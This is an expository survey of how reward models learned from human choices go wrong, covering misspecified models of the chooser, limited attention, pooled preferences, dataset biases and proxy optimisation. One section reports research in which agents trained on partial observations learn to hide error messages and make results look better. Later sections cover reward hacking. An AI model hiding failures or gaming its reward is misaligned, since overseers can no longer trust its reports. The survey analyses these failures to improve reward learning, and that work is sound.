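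Neither change alters the ranking of policies in the setting where the reward was learned, but both can matter a great deal elsewhere. If the airline raises the chance of a standby seat to 90%, the ordinary traveller expects 3.6 from the ticket and the strange one 0.4. An assistant that had learned the strange version would stop buying standby tickets just as they became more attractive. An assistant that discounts by 0.95 instead of 0.9 counts the charge for leaving the lounge as 95, so each visit lowers its total reward by 5. With a discount of 0.85, each visit raises the total by 5, and the assistant will route people through the lounge for no reason.

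*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the model of the chooser can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate had supposed in 2023 that a slightly wrong discount factor would give a slightly wrong result. The lounge example shows why it might not. Behaviour puts no limit on Φ, and if Φ were 10,000 instead of 100, the leftover from the same small error would be 500. On a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the largest possible difference, any mistake about the discount factor, or about how actions lead to outcomes, can cause an error of about 0.5, which means the inferred reward function is almost unrelated to the true one.

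These worst-case results show that no guarantee exists, but a learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to assign 10,000 to a lounge. One of the proofs, about small disturbances in the observed behaviour, relies entirely on people who are almost indifferent to everything. Still, needing the exact discount factor is a problem. Researchers often choose it for convenience, and a large body of behavioural research finds that instead of discounting by a constant fraction, people discount the near future more steeply than the far future.

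### What people judge when they judge a clip

A learner can also use the wrong model of what people are comparing. When annotators choose between two short clips of behaviour, the standard method assumes that they add up the reward earned within each clip and tend to prefer the larger sum. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a speeding car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because the scrape lowers the reward in the second and the crash happens after the first ends, but most people would prefer the second.

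Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a clip's decisions fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

where the value of a situation is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there on. Suppose each step costs 1 and the goal is four steps away, so the starting value is −4. Two steps towards the goal earn −2 and leave a value of −2, for a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. Two steps away from it also earn −2 but leave a value of −6, for a regret of 4. Since both sums are −2, the standard model predicts that people choose between the clips at random. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices go to the clip that approaches the goal.

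Using the wrong model of human choices can make predictions less accurate, and it can also produce a reward function that favors the wrong behavior. Adding a constant to every reward changes no Bradley–Terry prediction, which is harmless when the reward model scores whole answers. It can be harmful when the reward is given at every step and the task ends at the goal. If each step has a reward of −1, adding 2 makes it +1. Clips of equal length still differ by the same amount, so the standard model fits the choices equally well with either reward function. But when each step earns +1, the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Knox and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments, where the standard model performed catastrophically in tasks of varying length until they added a workaround.

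If people choose by regret, then enough choices, covering every possible pair of clips, provably identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. No such guarantee holds if people choose by the sum of rewards in each clip. One failure occurs when they make no mistakes. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. The gamble gains half a point on average, so it is worth taking, but with a prize of 9 it would lose half a point on average. Someone who compares clips of the three outcomes and never errs will prefer winning to nothing and nothing to losing in both cases, so their choices can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. In this model, only occasional mistakes reveal how far apart two sums are, because mistakes become rarer as the difference grows.

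Knox and colleagues also collected choices from people about a simulated delivery task, in which a vehicle crosses a grid to reach a destination. The regret model predicted these choices better than the sum model did, and the rewards it learned led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. This supports regret as the better description of people's choices, but only in one simple task. The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is less likely in harder tasks. It also assumes that they ignore luck, though somebody might reasonably prefer the clip in which a lottery ticket wins. An annotation guide could steer people towards judging either outcomes or decisions, but if it doesn't, the basis of their judgement is also unstated.

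### Close in value or hard to see

If the frequency of people's mistakes is the only clue to the size of a gap, then anything else that affects how often they err will distort the learned reward. Attention is an obvious candidate. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption with

log-odds of choosing one option over another = default + attention × true difference

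The true difference is the one the person would see after weighing everything relevant. Attention is a non-negative number that varies between comparisons. The default is a pull towards one option that is unrelated to its value, such as its place on the screen. The formula's form is based on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine their options only as far as the effort seems worth it.

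Suppose the traveller would pay $200 to avoid changing airports mid-journey. That is 2 points on the earlier scale, so with full attention (a value of 1) and no default, the traveller avoids the change 88% of the time. Now suppose the change appears only in the website's small print, and attention to it falls to 0.05. The log-odds drop to 0.1, and the traveller avoids the change 52.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would put the tacit preference at $10 instead of $200.

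An even split can therefore mean that two options are close in value, or that they are far apart and the difference is hard to see. More labels of the same kind won't distinguish these cases, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and true difference. Low attention also increases the number of labels needed to learn even which option is better. Xing derives a minimum that grows with the inverse square of attention. The formula requires at least 324 labels when attention is 0.1, and 1,296 when it is 0.05, to tell a true difference of +1 from −1 with at most a 5% chance of error. This is a problem for safety, since a subtle factual error or a hidden risk may matter more than clumsy wording that everyone spots, yet require more labels to learn. The remedy is to ask in a way that raises attention to the difference.

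Uneven attention can shrink a value. Worse, it can reverse a ranking even when most people get every comparison right. In one example, three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and a small number e sets the overall level of attention.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log-odds for the better response | Share choosing it if e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
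| A against B | 1 | e | e | 60% |
| B against C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% |
| A against C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% |

Whatever is wrong with C is glaring next to B, while A's advantages are subtle. The reward model must now give each response one score so that differences between scores come as close as possible to the observed log-odds. If annotators see each pair equally often, the least-squares solution for each response is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three:

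A = (e + e)/3 = 0.67e

B = (−e + 5e)/3 = 1.33e

C = (−e − 5e)/3 = −2e

So B comes first, although A is better and most people prefer A to B. For small e, the Bradley–Terry fit gives almost the same numbers. For larger e, we can find the order by adding up each response's win rates. This works because, when annotators see every pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit makes each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and so ranks the responses by total wins. With e at 0.4, B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of those with C, a total of 1.28. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, a total of 1.20. B ranks above A because it beats C, a bad response, much more often than A does.

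This does not contradict the result that noisy-choice models find the best policy as long as people usually choose the best action. That result assumes the learner can give every action in every situation its own reward, so it can always reproduce the observed behaviour exactly. A reward model that scores responses, however, must use the same score for B when comparing it with A and with C, and here no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

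### The cycle test

Xing proves that some set of scores fits the choices exactly when the log-odds around every loop of options add up to zero. Log-odds are differences between scores, so they must cancel around a loop, just as changes in height cancel on a walk that ends where it started. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores reproduce these choices.

Real votes fail this test, but only slightly. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. From a published set of 57,477 votes, Xing dropped the ties and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Loops that didn't add up to zero accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds. In simulations where one score per model fully determined the odds of each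 vote, chance alone produced 2.5% on average, and only about 8 in 1,000 simulations reached 4.2%.

The excess is real but small, and the best set of scores loses only a few thousandths of a bit of information per vote. No single loop stands out. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence (p = 0.06), and including rarely compared models removes it. A leaderboard built from these votes is probably not far wrong. But the votes are used here to score whole models, averaged over thousands of questions. A reward model has to score individual answers, and what people notice may vary much more from one comparison of answers to the next.

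Passing the cycle test would be weak reassurance anyway. Suppose people give every comparison equal attention but favour answers in a familiar format by a fixed amount. The format bonuses in the log-odds cancel around every loop, so the choices perfectly fit a set of scores equal to attention × true reward + format bonus. The test can detect attention that varies between comparisons, but it misses a consistent tacit bias, which becomes part of the learned reward.

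Richer reward models don't solve the problem, because the choices are ambiguous. The formula fits the data with any true rewards and any levels of attention, as long as each default is set to whatever remains of the observed log-odds. This is a smaller-scale version of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, with attention and defaults in the role of the planner. Ruling out defaults narrows the possibilities, but any rewards that rank each compared pair as the majority does will still fit, given suitable attention. In the example, A, B and C could be worth 2, 1 and 0, or 100, 1 and 0.

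Evidence other than the choices themselves can narrow this down. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, in 31,854 trials. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference. The same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times gave some information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step increase in the true difference, although people may also look longer at what they are about to choose. Judging tilted bars is very different from judging essays, but annotation software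 usually records how long each decision takes, so developers could test whether the same pattern holds for language models.

### Choices pooled from different people

Reward models usually learn from the choices of many people at once, rather than the single person considered so far, and the training data rarely record what each person had in mind. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a single reward function fitted to such pooled choices ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every other option a voter ranks below it.

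Suppose an assistant learns to recommend restaurants from people's choices among four of them. Restaurant A is a popular steakhouse, and the other three have vegetarian dishes. Most people, 60% of them, rank the restaurants A, B, C, D. The remaining 40% are vegetarians, who never mention it, and rank them B, C, D, A. The average scores are

A = 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

B = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4

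C = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4

D = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

B gets the highest fitted reward, although 60% of people prefer A to B. As with the three responses above, the fit ranks responses by total wins, and B beats C and D every time. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards imply that 69% of people would choose B over A, but the true figure is 40%.

B is a defensible recommendation, since everyone ranks it first or second while 40% rank A last. Someone booking a table for a mixed group might well pick it. But nobody decided to use this rule, and its result depends on options that are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. If the developer had left C and D out of the data, the same people's tastes would have put A first, and the assistant would have recommended a steakhouse to vegetarians. An assistant with a single reward can't find out who is vegetarian and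 recommend A to some people and B to others, as a waiter would.

Pooling also complicates the cycle test. Everyone in this example has a consistent ranking, but no set of scores fits the combined choices. Everyone prefers B to C and most people prefer A to B, so scores would imply that A beats C by an even wider margin than B does, but A beats C only 60 to 40. Xing acknowledges that the loops in the Chatbot Arena votes could have arisen this way, because the votes combine many people and many questions. The test shows that no single set of scores explains the votes, but it doesn't show whether the cause is uneven attention or people who want different things.

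### What the chooser doesn't see

Even attentive annotators can judge only what they see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study annotators who see part of what an AI system did and fill in the rest from their own expectations. Suppose that installing a program correctly is worth 10 and failing is worth 0, and that an annotator expects from experience that a clean log means success nine times out of ten. The annotator then gives a failed installation 0 if the agent shows the error message, but 9 if the agent hides it. The learned reward therefore favours hiding errors, even though the annotator made no mistake given the evidence and cares only about whether the program works.

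Lang and colleagues prove that when annotators see only part of what a system does, training on their choices can, under certain conditions, produce systems that make their results look better than they are, impress the annotator at the expense of the task, or both. A developer who knows exactly what the annotators saw, and what they believed about the rest, can sometimes infer the true reward. In other cases, several reward functions remain possible even with this knowledge, because outcomes that look identical to the annotator never lead to different choices.

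Dandekar and colleagues (2025) also examine how annotators' beliefs about what the system can do shape their choices. Suppose people compare two routes for a delivery robot. The stairs are three minutes faster than the lift, but a fall is as bad as a 20-minute delay. An annotator who thinks the robot falls on one trip in four expects the stairs to save three minutes but lose the equivalent of five to falls, and so chooses the lift. If the robot really falls on one trip in a hundred, the stairs are better by 2.8 minutes. The annotator wants fast, safe deliveries, but these choices look the same as those of someone who dislikes stairs. A reward model that learns this dislike will keep the robot using the lift no matter how well it climbs stairs.

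## Which unstated considerations do reward models pick up?

In the flight example, the traveller's true utility was known, so any error in the learned reward was easy to see. The true utility of real annotators is unknown, but researchers can look for what the preferred responses have in common across thousands of real choices, then test whether reward models trained on such choices reward the same things. They have found values that no instruction mentioned and habits that annotators would probably reject, and the data often don't show whether a particular preference is a value or a habit.

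### Reading a preference dataset

Most earlier studies measured preferences that researchers already suspected people had, such as favouring long answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can also find preferences nobody thought to look for.

An embedding model turns each response in a pair into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and the researchers subtract one list from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns 32 features and reconstructs the difference for each pair using only about four of them. This limit tends to make each feature correspond to one recognisable kind of difference. A feature's value is positive when response A has more of it and negative when response B does.

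Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in a few words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers discard a description if the marks don't correlate with the feature's values.

Only the last step uses people's choices. For each feature, the researchers fit

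P(A chosen) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

where α is a constant. This is essentially the Bradley–Terry model with a very simple reward, made of one feature and the length of the response. Including length matters because people often choose the longer answer, and many other features tend to come with length. The researchers then convert β into a change in win rate. A change of −31 points for refusing, for instance, means that of two equally long answers, the one that refuses wins about 35% of the time.

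The first two steps describe a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the features that vary between the options. The traveller's dislike of layovers, for example, was not measurable from pairs with equal layovers. The last step finds the dataset's expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which option people chose.

Real datasets also have gaps of this kind. PRISM and Community Alignment both told annotators to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mostly in tone and in whether they engage with the topic. In Community Alignment, one model was told to write four responses with diverse values, and these differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment. PRISM's annotators therefore had less chance to show through their choices how much they cared about the environment. A developer can check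 how the responses differ before paying anyone to label the pairs.

### What people's choices reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding problems. The table shows some of the expressed preferences they found in five of the datasets. Anthropic collected HH-RLHF to train helpful and harmless assistants, Chatbot Arena is the public voting site, and the Reddit data come from votes on comments.

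| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
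| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

Preferences differed between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while Arena's voters penalized refusals more than anything else. Developers often train on several datasets at once, so a single reward function has to compromise between the preferences of people who were asked different things.

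These few features capture much of what a reward model can learn. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features averaged 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices. On average across the datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so most of what predicts the choice in HH-RLHF is something the labels don't describe. Some of that may still be simple features of the text. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that reward models given only the text of HH-RLHF scored below 0.74 on the same scale, and that adding measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt raised the best model's score to 0.84.

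Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose a response. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features that were active for the same pair of responses, meaning those on which the two responses differed. At least one active feature matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for inactive features picked at random. Movva and colleagues treat this as validation, and it does show that the features capture differences people notice and talk about. It is weaker evidence about what influenced the choices, because a feature can be active without affecting anyone's choice, and people can sincerely cite a difference that didn't affect theirs.

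### Correlates and causes

A larger limitation, which Movva and colleagues acknowledge, is that their features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them. In the sustainability result, for example, the 34-point drop probably occurred because annotators rejected answers that strayed from the question. When someone asks for elegant outfits for a formal event, one response recommends renting or thrift shopping to be eco-friendly. A dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

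A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to reward relevance or to penalize talk of sustainability. Either rule fits most of the data, but the two would score answers differently when a user asks how to cut a factory's emissions. Movva and colleagues raise the second possibility as a risk but didn't test whether a reward model learns it.

A model can learn a feature that did not cause people's choices. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), the researchers planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in a language model's training data. For 5% of the prompts, they rewrote the example answers to show the trait, or added comparisons in which the preferred response had it and the rejected one did not. No annotator had asked for more formality, but the trained model produced it anyway.

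The Arena voters' dislike of refusals is a different problem, because many of them would presumably stand by it if someone pointed it out. That makes it a tacit value for the voters, even though a developer would reject it. In the examples where the feature was strongest, they had asked for sexual or otherwise harmful material and voted for the model that supplied it. Movva and colleagues took the developer's side and reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The score before the edits was 8.9%, and guessing gets 25%. The edits did not lower the model's overall score.

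This gain of 37 points probably overstates the improvement in judgement. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches datasets for surface clues to the right label, found that apologetic refusals in the safety part of RewardBench 2 almost perfectly predict which answer is preferred. A reward model that had only learned to score apologies highly would do well there, even if it couldn't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

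### Values that nobody listed

PRISM is the best example of choices conveying a value that nobody had written down. Its designers encouraged annotators to raise contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. The instruction to hold a values-guided conversation doesn't settle how a chatbot should handle these subjects, but the annotators' choices largely do. Responses that declined to express a view lost 14 points and those that asserted a definite opinion lost 8, while those with a neutral, non-partisan tone gained 9. When the subject was abortion, responses that addressed the question directly with substantive information gained 11. Together, these results describe a fairly specific norm of engaging with the question without preaching.

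Nobody asked PRISM's annotators whether they endorse that norm, so calling it a tacit value is an inference. But few of them would probably be embarrassed by it, whereas the shoppers would have been embarrassed about favoring the right-hand stockings. The method also found the norm without anyone first proposing it as a hypothesis.

Choices can also reveal tastes that differ from person to person. Community Alignment's annotators mostly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them tended to prefer paragraphs. A single reward function would apply the majority's preference to everyone. Without asking annotators how they like answers laid out, the researchers learned a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of each person's conversations. This slightly improved predictions of the person's other choices, by up to 1.1%.

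Whether a preference for lists is a value or a bias can depend on the prompt, though researchers usually classify it as a shallow bias. One annotator who chose a list of stops for a cycling tour explained that the format made the route easier to follow. The same person might be annoyed by a condolence letter written in bullet points. A reward model that gives lists a fixed bonus will therefore misjudge responses to some prompts.

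### From choices to rewards

A preference in the data may appear in the reward model at a different strength, or not at all. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) compared a reward model before and after its developers added HH-RLHF to its training data. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets, the qualities the dataset was supposed to teach. They called the other 17, including eloquence and a positive tone, spoilers. They then estimated how much each feature added to a response's reward, holding the others constant.

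Training did much of what the developers wanted. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, and afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence shrank from 1.40 to 0.81 but didn't disappear. The trained model also penalised responses that violated someone's privacy, a feature on the list of spoilers. Few annotators would disown a concern for privacy, and it is arguably a kind of harmlessness, so a feature missing from the stated targets can still be something people want.

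After training, the model still scored the response people rejected higher in 26% of pairs. In 8% of all pairs, it had matched the human choice before training but no longer did. The model was not the only source of these errors. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. Where it did find one, its label matched the human choice 86% of the time on pairs the reward model got right both before and after training, but only 34% of the time on pairs the reward model got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues attribute much of this to noisy data. The annotators may also have been responding to something outside the 19 features, which this analysis could not distinguish from noise. The reward models were small and old, and other language models sometimes gave different labels, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

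Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by changing one trait of an answer and leaving the rest alone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. Four reward models then scored 100 pairs for each trait, and three people judged each pair. Across the reward models and three commercial language models used as judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. On average, the traits had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clear positive correlation with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

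Some of this gap would appear even if a reward model had learned people's habits exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at a sample of the reward models' training data and found that when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that preference is equivalent to a bonus of about 0.18 for jargon. If two responses are otherwise identical, this bonus always gives the one with jargon the higher score, so a comparison that only records which score is higher would favor jargon 100% of the time.

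That can't explain why people and reward models had opposite preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a trait may become more noticeable when it is the only thing that changes. Another possibility is that people were choosing expertise, which often accompanies jargon in ordinary answers. The rewriting adds jargon without expertise, which would explain why raters no longer preferred the answers with jargon while the reward models still did.

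Lists were the exception. When only one of two responses in the training sample used a list, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. Both the reward models and the people judging the rewrites heavily favoured the list-like versions, and they disagreed in only about 15% of pairs. The reward models learned this preference accurately without a stated criterion.

Developers try to remove the best-documented biases, and sometimes overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. The oldest model could not tell right answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it often picked the right answer once that answer was padded to about 480 words. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to discourage verbosity, marked down correct answers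 for being long. All five also penalised doubt, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. This fits the dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF, where the annotators may simply have wanted an answer when one was available.

These models have a counterpart to the list habit, since their accuracy changed with where the correct option appeared in a list. They also gave slightly higher or lower rewards to text that resembled the style of particular language models. Not all such biases come from annotators, because a reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma differ in the values they reward, even when both are trained on the same preference data. Auditing only that data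 would therefore not reveal the difference.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Developers normally test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons from the same dataset that they kept out of training. A high score shows that the model can predict people's choices on pairs like those, but not what it bases its predictions on, because anything that correlated with the preferred answer in the training pairs will usually correlate with it in the held-out pairs too.

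Suppose that the longer of two answers is also the better one in 90% of pairs, and that annotators pick the better answer 75% of the time. A reward model that judges quality perfectly will match their choices on 75% of new pairs. One that only counts words will match on

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%

The difference is five points, so the word counter could easily be mistaken for a slightly weaker model. But it picks the wrong answer every time the shorter one is better, which happens in one pair in ten.

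Roboticists call it causal confusion when a model learns something that accompanies the cause of a reward instead of the cause itself. Tien, He and colleagues made the first systematic study of this in rewards learned from comparisons, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They used simulated robots and generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so human biases could not have caused any confusion. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons.

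| Robot's task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how this happens. Let d be the spoon's distance in centimetres in front of the patient's mouth, with negative values behind it. The robot should bring the spoon as close to the mouth as possible, so this part of the true reward is −|d|. The reward model learned something closer to −d. The two agree when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the training examples. Behind the face, −d keeps rising, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head than for feeding the patient.

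Higher test accuracy didn't always lead to better behaviour. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the simulated choices, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. In another version of the feeding task, a robot trained on the learned reward succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included the food on the spoon, and 4% when they didn't. The comparisons still depended on spilled food, so the reward model was fitted to them using the inputs it had, including the angle of one of the robot's joints. These were small networks with a handful of inputs. A reward model built on a large language model encodes far more knowledge about the world, but the tests with rewritten answers suggest that it can still have the same problem.

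Public benchmarks can have the same weakness as held-out pairs. *UNMASK* found that in RewardBench 2, markdown headers strongly predicted the preferred answer on factual questions, and a teacherly opening line strongly predicted it on math questions.

Some newer reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, which developers can check. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with those of human annotators and judged that 20–30% of correct verdicts rested on flawed critiques. When models solved maths problems, correct answers rarely rested on flawed reasoning. A model that reasons badly about which of two responses is better will still be right half the time by luck, but a flawed derivation seldom produces the right number.

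In one example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the prompt asked for adverts for an app called Tips, each under 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two sets, mainly because the first left out the app's name and exceeded the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred the second set. o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons, including the missing name and the broken limit. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead cited the second set's emojis and a heading that said the adverts were under 100 characters. Across a larger set of comparisons, even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. The reasons a model or a person writes down may not be what produced the verdict, but a judge that relies on a heading for the character count will be easy to fool.

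## What happens when an optimiser pursues the learned reward?

Held-out accuracy is an average over previously collected responses. An optimiser shifts the system's output towards responses with the highest learned reward, including any that score highly by mistake. A mistake too rare to affect the average can therefore determine what the system does.

Researchers distinguish the proxy reward, the learned one that the optimiser maximises, from the gold reward, the standard of what people really want. Experimenters have to choose something to stand in for the gold reward.

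### Good predictor, bad target

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a system can answer a prompt in three ways. The true quality of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which annotators rewarded although it does not affect whether an answer is acceptable. A tacit bias would produce a reward like this.

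| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

C is the worst answer, but the proxy gives it the highest reward, by 0.02. An ordinary test would barely reveal this error. If a tester repeatedly draws two different answers from the starting policy, the proxy scores the better one higher about 92% of the time, because nearly every such pair is A against B, which the proxy ranks correctly.

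RLHF reweights the starting probabilities by exp(reward/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. At τ = 0.05, the ratio of B's probability to A's is multiplied by e^(−2.8) ≈ 0.06, and the ratio of C's to A's by e^0.4 ≈ 1.49.

| τ | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.857 |
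| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is an improvement. Once B has almost disappeared, the only choice left is between A and C, and the proxy ranks those two in the wrong order. Anyone watching only the proxy reward would see steady progress throughout.

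Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove that in general expected quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and proxy reward under the current policy, as 1/τ rises. Expected quality therefore improves as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better among those the system currently gives. A held-out test checks much the same relationship, but among the answers the system gave at the start. In the example, the covariance turns negative near τ = 0.035, where expected quality peaks at about 0.862.

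### Objectives that nobody listed

In that example the proxy rewards something it shouldn't. A proxy can also leave out something that matters, as the booking assistant's did after it learned only from flights with equal layovers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that optimising such a proxy can make the omitted thing worse, because the things people care about usually compete for the same limited resources. An assistant that looks only at price has no reason to lengthen layovers, but it will end up choosing long ones because the cheapest seats tend to be on inconvenient routes.

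They illustrate this with a recommender system that affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers find well-being and diversity hard to measure, and tell the system to maximise the other two. Suppose it begins with a ranking that does well on the two attributes they left out.

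| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Utility rises at first because the system started out neglecting revenue and engagement, so a small loss of diversity greatly increases both. Later, the same loss of diversity produces smaller gains. The system still reduces diversity whenever doing so raises the proxy, because it gives diversity no weight.

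Unlisted attributes provably end up at their minimum. Suppose the system had settled with some diversity left. Giving up a little more diversity would free resources for revenue and raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum.

A second theorem says that utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, but it needs several assumptions:

- The proxy stays the same forever, and the optimiser keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get.
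- Every attribute uses up the shared resource.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more than the last.
- At least one unlisted attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

The recommender's loss is modest because diversity and well-being can't go below zero here. If the limit applied to the sum of the attributes instead of the sum of their squares, the system could swap well-being for revenue one for one without changing total utility. The theorem is therefore most worrying for attributes that can get very bad and that people value more as they become scarce, such as health or trust. It applies less to a policy that a KL penalty keeps close to its starting point, because optimisation may stop while the trades are still beneficial.

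### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

One could hope to find a simplified reward that leaves things out without ever misleading the optimiser. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out how often such rewards exist. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy reward of π < proxy reward of π′

true reward of π > true reward of π′

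A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies, π and π′, for which switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

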